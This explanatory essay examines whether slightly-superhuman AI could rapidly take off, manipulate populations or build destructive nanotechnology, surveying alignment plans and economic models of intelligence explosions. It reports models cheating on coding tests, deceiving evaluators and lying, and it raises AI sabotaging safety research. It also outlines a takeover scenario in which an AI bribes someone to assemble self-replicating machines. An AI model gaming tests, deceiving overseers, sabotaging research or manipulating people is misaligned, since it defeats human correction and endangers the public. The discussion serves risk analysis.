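# Could AI slightly better than humans manipulate whole populations, become superintelligent within months or design destructive nanotechnology quickly?

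## What are the three claims, and what do they say about early AI?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals match the ones its developers intended. Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment will be, and much of the disagreement concerns the period of near-human AI, when AI is about as good as skilled people at most intellectual work, or slightly better. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The transition from near-human AI to superintelligence is called takeoff, and it could be slow, lasting many years, or rapid, finishing within months.

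AI companies already plan for systems close to human level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work, which makes sense only if the earlier systems are safe enough to learn from.

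### The reassuring argument

Several researchers think they will be. Their reasons differ in detail, but the argument usually runs like this:

1. Near-human AI will arrive before superintelligence, and people will have it for long enough to study it.
2. It will be too weak to overpower society, even if its aims are bad.
3. Its faults will therefore come to light while people can still correct them.
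4. What people learn from correcting those faults will mostly hold for somewhat more capable systems.
5. Near-human AI, once corrected, can do much of the work of making its successors safe.

The gradual arrival depends on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They expect no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually. Developers can then test their methods at each level of ability before moving to the next, and do not need a method today that would work on an arbitrarily capable AI.

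On the weakness of early AI, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Garriga-Alonso thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed a very smooth trend.

There is some evidence that faults do show. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a few in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), all from the first models that developers trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 deceived its evaluators at high rates, and o3 lied a lot. None of this was catastrophic, and Leike now thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. But researchers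 could see these faults, which makes them poor evidence about faults that a more capable system would be both inclined and able to hide. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more guarded than Leike. It reports that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes.

Using AI to help align its successors has been a company plan since at least 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) recounts how OpenAI announced a team that would have four years to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Shah and colleagues call a similar process bootstrapping, with the condition that the help is worth having only if the earlier correction of faults has worked. An aligned model will do its best when it helps to align the next one. Monitoring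 and access controls may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they cannot make it do good research, and sabotage in novel research may be hard to detect.

In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, calls the period in which all this would have to happen a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough, given human countermeasures, to disempower humanity. Carlsmith is not sure that people will get to use it, and doubts that it would last long.

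### The three objections

The best-known case against the reassuring argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He posted the essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in June 2022, and MIRI publishes a later edition. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad rather than specialised ability.) Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its long online supplement.

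**Rapid takeoff.** This objection disputes the assumption that people will have near-human AI for long enough to study it. *AGI Ruin* begins with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. Yudkowsky concludes that neither human ability nor human learning speed will cap what AI can do. AlphaZero is good evidence against a ceiling at the human level but weaker evidence about speed, because a Go program can play itself millions of times and learn at once who won, and very little research works like that. Yudkowsky also expects that a sharp gain in ability would break many safety measures at the same time. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and then, late and quite suddenly, people invented contraception.

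On a page of the book's supplement titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably". They compare AI progress to a pile of uranium, in which the reaction dies out if each neutron yields slightly fewer than one further neutron and runs away if it yields slightly more, although the underlying physics is the same. They suspect that intelligence has similar thresholds, because a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but otherwise much like it. One possible threshold for AI is the start of recursive self-improvement, when AI systems build smarter AI systems, which then do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where the thresholds lie, and they say their main conclusion does not depend on a fast takeoff. But they warn that if people wait until AI is a little better than every human at every mental task, there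 may be very little time left.

*The Problem*, an essay that makes a similar argument, gives another reason to expect that AI would stay only briefly at the level of the best human scientists. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but an AI developer can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

A rapid takeoff would weaken the reassuring argument. Shah and colleagues already think it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway acceleration. The continuity they rely on concerns the size of each step in ability, and they place no limit on how quickly the steps follow one another in calendar time. Their answer to speed is to have AI do more of the safety work. A rapid takeoff would therefore make the plan in which people do the studying at their own pace unworkable, and the other plan would depend almost entirely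 on AI systems whose alignment people have had little time to check.

**Large-scale manipulation.** Persuasion is changing someone's mind through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *AGI Ruin* lists several kinds of system with which the first serious mistake would be fatal. One is a system "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" that has any two-way channel to people. Yudkowsky compares the human mind to an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with the full design, that person could not see why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. People also understand their own minds poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis suggest, so a superintelligence might influence them in ways they could observe but not understand.

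If near-human AI could manipulate whole populations, it could overpower society by getting people to act for it. It would also be harder to correct, because it could mislead the people who judge whether it behaves well. Yudkowsky notes that human raters make predictable errors, which a system trained to win their approval can learn to exploit.

The air-conditioner comparison is about superintelligence, but *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies the objection to near-human AI. It points to "AI psychosis", an informal term for delusions that people develop during long exchanges with chatbots, and argues that some users have already wrecked their lives serving an AI persona. Such cases show that some people are vulnerable to present systems. It is a much larger claim that an AI could choose whom to affect, steer those people towards its own goal, and do so with enough of them to matter.

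**Quick development of destructive nanotechnology.** This claim concerns atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea in *Nanosystems* (1992). According to Open Philanthropy, a funder that looked into the subject, Drexler proposed positioning reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. The word "nanotechnology" on its own is confusing because it now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of a 2015 conversation with Drexler.

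In the scenario of *AGI Ruin*, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins and send the proteins back. It bribes or persuades someone to mix them in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory. The factory builds "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of stiff, diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. These spread through the atmosphere and into human bloodstreams, then kill everyone at a set time. An AI with this technology would not need society's factories or consent, so this objection also challenges the assumption that early AI would be weak. The scenario depends a little on the claim about manipulation, since somebody has to mix the proteins, but one gullible or well-paid person would be enough.

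By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares gave nanotechnology a smaller role. They still think a superintelligence could probably develop it, but the supplement's page on *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* explains that they deliberately left it out of the book's takeover story because they believe humanity would lose anyway. In the story, a pandemic kills people instead. The story's AI, Sable, is not far beyond present systems. AI in Context's comparison of the book with its own video version, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several of Sable's abilities as missing from the most powerful models of the time but plausible within a few years.

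None of the three objections addresses the assumption that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares attack that assumption separately, in *A Closer Look at Before and After*. In their analogy, you test whether your colleague Bob would make a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of your town. You learn little from his good behaviour, because the townspeople can still beat him up, and he knows it. An AI too weak to take over is in a similar position. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about what people can learn from such systems.

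### Possible, possible for a superintelligence, possible soon

People on both sides of this debate often confuse three questions: whether something is physically possible, whether a superintelligence could do it, and whether a system slightly better than humans could do it soon. The reassuring argument is about near-human AI, so only a yes to the third question directly refutes it.

The difference is clearest for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares use biology to argue that it is physically possible. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that a superintelligence could design something better, because they see the task as mostly a matter of thinking. But they write on the same page that physical possibility "doesn't necessarily mean that early smarter-than-human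 AIs could actually build" such technology.

The same goes for manipulation. We can't infer what an AI with the social skills of a very good salesman could achieve from the fact that cult leaders and demagogues have moved large crowds by talking, or from the plausible claim that a superintelligence would do better than they did. On takeoff, the reassuring argument depends on how quickly near-human AI could become superintelligent, not on how quickly a superintelligence could then improve itself, which might well be very fast.

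The critics' texts say less about early AI than one might expect. The claims in *AGI Ruin* are mostly about a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers", and the essay does not say how far above human ability that is. It grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems that will not kill them. The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also about superintelligence. A review in Lawfare lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions they leave unsettled, and *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* complains that the book treats AI as either too weak to help with alignment or too dangerous to trust.

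That complaint seems fair, because the reassuring argument depends on the middle ground it describes. The critics can reply that this middle ground may last only a few months. If so, the question of what a superintelligence could do becomes urgent almost as soon as near-human AI exists. The claim about takeoff therefore supports the other two and matters more than either.

One way to separate these questions is to quantify them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers define a technology concretely, state their assumptions about the AI's ability, speed, number of copies and the equipment it controls, and then estimate how long that AI would need to develop the technology. Few AI takeover scenarios include such an estimate.

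### What "slightly better than humans" means in December 2026

Any such estimate needs a description of the AI, and "slightly better than humans" is not a good one because current systems are extremely uneven. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics but remain weak at open-ended research, where part of the work is deciding what to try next.

Whether a system like this is above or below human level depends on the task, and an average over tasks would hide what matters most. Waiting for the weakest skills to catch up does not help much, because by the time AI equals skilled people at everything, it will be far beyond them at many things. *The Problem* suggests dropping the idea of "human-level" AI and expecting a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. For the three objections, it is more useful to ask about particular abilities, since rapid takeoff requires skill at AI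 research, mass manipulation requires skill with people, and nanotechnology requires chemistry and laboratory engineering. A system could be superhuman at one of these and mediocre at the others.

Because the claims differ, so does the evidence for them. Nobody can observe a takeoff in advance, so researchers build mathematical models of it, many adapted from growth economics, using data from AI laboratories on how much AI speeds up research and how much progress extra research produces. These models are only as reliable as their assumptions about what happens beyond the range of the data.

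Persuasion is easier to study, because experimenters can measure people's opinions before and after they talk to an AI. But changing people's opinions in an experiment is far short of gaining power over a population, and the useful evidence about gaining such power comes from history and politics.

Physical and chemical calculations can help show what is possible in atomically precise manufacturing. What laboratories have built, and how long it took them, is evidence about what could happen soon, though how far it applies to AI is disputed. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better thinker needs fewer experiments and finds faster ones, so the pace of human laboratories would be a poor guide to an AI's pace.

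## How could AI research speed itself up?

The argument for rapid takeoff goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

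Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can improve itself need not do so ever faster. Suppose each AI designs a better successor, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. The AIs would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. Or suppose the improvements stay the same size but each takes longer to find, because the easy ones are gone. Progress would then slow, even though each machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would.

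In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good and also dispute the common assumption that an explosion must follow once AI can do all AI research. Many technologies help to improve themselves. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, for example, but this has not led to runaway progress in the chip industry. Takeoff depends on whether the acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster with no growth in human labour or computing power.

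Good's machine is also a superintelligence from the start, whereas a case for rapid takeoff has to begin with near-human AI.

### The standard model

Most recent work on the question adapts a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the AI version, the variable A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when an AI of a given ability needs less computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, efficiency doubled about every nine months.

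The model says how fast A rises, given the amount of research labour L:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is researchers' basic productivity, a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume a value below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last.

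Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so a constant human workforce makes slower and slower progress. Steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has likewise required more and more research labour, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI companies have so far kept up their pace partly by doubling or tripling their staff every year.

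Now let AI do the research. A company has a fixed amount of computing power, C. If efficiency doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing power to run, and the company can run twice as many. Research labour is therefore C × A. Putting that in place of L, and collecting the constants into a single k, gives:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Each gain in efficiency now adds researchers, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows progress by an amount that depends on β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate of efficiency rises as A rises. If the two are equal, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls toward zero.

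Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simplified example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. There are then two AIs. If the number of papers needed triples each time, two AIs take three months to write the six papers for the second doubling, and four AIs take four and a half months to write the 18 for the third. If the number grows by only half each time, two AIs write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but doublings get faster if each takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slower if each takes more.

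In this feedback loop, A is the efficiency of running an AI, whereas the GPT-2 figure is about the efficiency of training one. The two need not improve at the same rate, though Eth and Davidson estimate that both have been doubling roughly every six months. The model also assumes that the number of AI researchers grows while their ability stays the same. This assumption is conservative in one respect, since a real developer would try to improve both.

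### What "months" depends on

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over the research lasts four months. In the model, each later doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, and the time they take depends on λ − β as follows.

| λ − β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for ten if the first takes one month |
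|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 14 months | 81 months | 20 months |
| 0 | 4 months | 40 months | 10 months |
| 0.1 | 2 months | 30 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.3 | 19 days | 19 months | 5 months |

If λ − β is 0.1, progress accelerates indefinitely, but a thousandfold gain still takes two and a half years. If it is 0.3, the same gain takes more than a year and a half. So showing that AI progress would speed itself up is not enough to show that takeoff would be over within months.

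The last column shows that if the first doubling takes one month, a thousandfold gain takes ten months even with no acceleration. The starting speed therefore matters as much as the feedback. It depends on things such as how many AI researchers a company can run when they first become good enough. Eth and Davidson suggest that automation would cut the doubling time to roughly a month or two.

Published values of the exponents do not settle the matter. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) takes 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from earlier work, only for illustration. If the first doubling takes four months, the difference of 0.39 between them gives ten doublings in 16 months. But a λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which Jones's model normally rules out.

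Economists also use "explosive" for changes that take years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. That would transform the world, but too slowly to count as a rapid takeoff.

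Even if we knew the right exponents, we wouldn't know how many doublings of efficiency separate near-human AI from superintelligence. It could be three or thirty. A thousand times as many competent researchers might find the ideas that lead to superintelligence, or might mostly get in each other's way.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether λ exceeds β is partly an empirical question. Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, or r, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, AI progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

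The advantage of r is that it can be estimated from the history of human research. In a field where efficiency and the number of researchers have both grown steadily, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. Eth and Davidson collect several such figures, most of them from Epoch AI. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs to learn from, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. They also calculate a value of 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, but they advise treating that figure with even more caution than the others.

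They then raise their estimate of r because efficiency figures leave out both new abilities and the improvements made after a model's main training. Each omission might justify up to a doubling of r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the historical gains came while computing power for experiments was also growing fast, and r would be lower without that growth. With hardware held fixed, their range becomes 0.5 to 2.

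The tipping point is near the middle of that range, so the evidence doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate or fizzle. The adjustments are mostly judgement, and they are large enough to move the estimate from one to the other. The raw figures have problems too, because the number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort when their quality and equipment change. Eth and Davidson acknowledge these problems, and conclude only that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene. They expect r to fall to zero eventually as software approaches its physical limits, but see no reason why those limits should lie just above human ability.

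Even a fizzle could bring fast progress. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and efficiency first doubles in 30 days. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Despite this slowdown, efficiency rises about thirtyfold in ten months, in systems that could already do the work of AI researchers at the start.

Even a precise value of r would not determine how fast progress would accelerate. For example, r is 1.5 if λ is 1 and β is two thirds, but also if λ is a half and β is one third. If the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take about 17 months in the first case and 25 in the second. Chan and colleagues derive a timetable from r, using central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within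 about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

A more basic objection is that the model treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe. Tadepalli therefore separates progress that lowers the cost of research tasks AI can already do from progress that increases the share of tasks it can do.

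AI research can keep accelerating only if AI both needs less computing power for each task and takes on more of the tasks, with returns above 1 on both. If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks eventually limit the pace, however fast everything else goes. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work, and the number of AI systems doing research doesn't grow.

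Tadepalli's central estimates narrowly meet that test. The estimate for the share of tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold, but the one for efficiency is only 1.07. That is because the cost of running AI on fixed tasks has been falling about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of every input, both conditions held in 49% of cases. This is not a 49% chance of an explosion, as Tadepalli also warns, because that percentage depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

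This work also weakens the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that an explosion is impossible as long as humans must do any part of the research. In Tadepalli's model, humans always have some tasks to do, but the share of tasks left to humans can shrink quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating.

### How much must each gain in ability add?

Cunningham and colleagues approach the problem from the AI's abilities rather than its running costs. Their loop has three links. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, higher efficiency makes AI models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the whole loop:

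(efficiency gained per unit of research) × (ability gained per unit of efficiency) × (research effort gained per unit of ability) > 1

If the product is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one through the loop and the acceleration sustains itself, while below 1 each improvement leads to a smaller one. Good's argument establishes only that the product is above zero.

The first elasticity is again the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues use a growth factor of 3 per year for both efficiency and research effort, so the ratio of the growth rates is 1.

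To estimate the second elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. In past models, multiplying the computing power spent on training by about 2.7 (*e*, the base of natural logarithms) added roughly 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in computing power, so the second elasticity is 6.5.

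Nobody has measured the third factor well, so they solve for it. The product of 1, 6.5 and the unknown exceeds 1 only if the unknown exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point must make AI research about 15% more productive. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and at roughly 15% a point, compounded, that is just enough to double research effort. This is the same tipping point as in the toy model with the papers.

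One point is a small step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised the company's research productivity by 15%.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. For Opus 4.8, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a person gets done, at about four. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. The uplift would have needed to be about tenfold to reach the threshold.

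Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers do not speed up research by the same factor, since research also needs computing power. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit of each point was growing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An acceleration would depend on the benefit of the latest point, which may be much larger than the average.

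The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, instead of threefold, when all the methods that go into a model are counted. If research effort still tripled each year, the first elasticity would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would be above it. But research effort may have grown faster than that, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is a good guide to what companies should measure, but it is weak evidence that AI is still safely short of a self-sustaining acceleration.

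All of these conditions could also fail later even if they hold at first, because of shortages of computing power or data.

### Narrow and broad abilities

The three-link loop needs only the abilities that improve AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. An AI could keep getting better at making AI training cheaper while improving only slowly at giving legal advice, managing people or doing laboratory work.

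They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. In algorithms, software and much of mathematics, a computer can check answers quickly, so an AI can try something and learn from the result millions of times. In messier work, feedback may take months and may be wrong. If training data for such work is scarce, each doubling of efficiency could add less to broad ability than the last, even as the doublings come faster.

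A narrow acceleration would not directly produce superintelligence, or the skills that mass manipulation and nanotechnology require. It might do so indirectly, because an AI that is superb at inventing learning algorithms could find one that learns messy skills from very few examples, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues mention. The distinction is a reason to expect a delay between the two kinds of acceleration, but it doesn't tell us how long the delay would be.

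The narrow acceleration might be short. Suppose training an AI has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only the second. Even if they make it free, the total cost falls only by half. Similarly, nobody can more than double the efficiency of software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress meets the condition for acceleration for a while and then stops meeting it. An observer who saw only the first part could easily mistake it for the beginning of an explosion.

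### Does anything actually blow up?

When λ exceeds β, the standard model predicts that efficiency will become infinite in a finite time, at a point mathematicians call a singularity. In the example with λ − β at 0.3, the tenth doubling takes 19 days, the twentieth about two days and the thirtieth seven hours. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 21 months.

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects infinite efficiency. The usual view is that the curve may fit for a long time, but something will intervene before it reaches infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* describes a precedent. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade or so of their paper.

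In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that the singularity is largely a product of the mathematics. The standard equation assumes that every gain in efficiency goes back into research at once. In practice, researchers have to come up with an idea, test it, train a new model and put it to work before that model can contribute ideas. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. The final training of a leading model alone can take three months or more.

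When progress comes in steps like these, a singularity requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, because any finite number of finite improvements adds up to something finite. Ord shows that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite and the improvements also add up without limit.

An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In it, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. If designing and making a new computer always takes at least some minimum time, however short, the speed never becomes infinite.

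Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations of AI can shrink towards zero. An AI can already rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But that improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, such as 10% every month. If the rate instead rises to 20% the next month, 30% the month after, and so on, the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential curve but never becomes infinite. The standard equation doesn't allow this, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it ends in a singularity, but slightly different equations do. For instance, if A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, it follows an exponential of an exponential,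 which is finite at every date. Ord finds that models with a minimum generation time normally produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity when the feedback is strong.

In Ord's own sketch of an intelligence explosion, progress begins as exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each cycle of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises. When the cycles can get no shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the technology approaches some limit. AI could become far more capable during the middle phases.

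A process with no singularity can still be more dangerous over the next few years than a process with one. Two of Ord's examples show this, if the generation times are read as years. In the first, the *n*th trip around the loop takes 1/*n* years and multiplies A by 2^A. This has no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit. But if A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four trips, which take about two years. In the second, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to A. This has a singularity after about a hundred years, but A rises by only about 2 in the first two years.

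Ord's result also means that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because whether one occurs depends on the process's whole future course. An estimate that the three-link loop is above or below 1 today gives some evidence about that course, but the figure can change as AI improves. Ord suggests that companies also report their generation times, which show how much room is left for the loop to speed up.

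AI could overtake people without self-sustaining acceleration. As Ord points out, if automation made AI research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

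## Could a shortage of computing power or data stop the speed-up?

In the models in the previous section, research only requires enough researchers. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training an AI model and measuring how well it does. These tests take a great deal of computing power, and most ideas fail. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and only 10% into the final training of its models.

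Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it doesn't create more chips. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, and local opposition can stop them, as it did with at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. During a takeoff of a few months, a company's computing power would be roughly fixed, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Models of takeoff often leave out this limit, an omission Tadepalli calls "an important restriction".

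### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equal weights on experiment compute (K) and research labour (L), it gives research output (Y) as:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All three start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) reflects how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, output is the average of the two, and extra researchers can make up for missing computing power. If ρ is a large negative number, output depends almost entirely on whichever input is scarcer.

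If K stays at 1 and the number of AI researchers grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, because a large number raised to a negative power is small. The formula then reduces to (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(−1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.4 that is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so the company's research never goes more than about 5.7 times as fast as at the start, however many researchers it adds.

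| ρ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |

A company that reached its ceiling would slow down, because ideas keep getting harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if ρ is negative and computing power stays fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as research goes on. In that case, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

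A ceiling on the speed-up doesn't rule out a rapid takeoff, though. Suppose superintelligence is three years away at today's pace of progress. Reaching it would take a year and a half at twice that pace, a little over six months at 5.7 times, and about five weeks at 32 times, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. So the dispute depends largely on the value of ρ, and on differences in ρ that look tiny.

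Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI took a value of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing and argued that an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency rose tenfold. But manufacturing is a poor guide to research, because a factory can't make washing machines without the machinery, whereas a good researcher can sometimes rule out an idea without testing it.

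How often that happens depends on how orderly the space of ideas is, as Cunningham (2025) points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*. If the value of each idea were an independent random draw, even a superintelligence would have to test them one by one. But if good ideas follow a pattern, an AI that grasps it can skip most of the tests.

### Evidence from AI companies' spending

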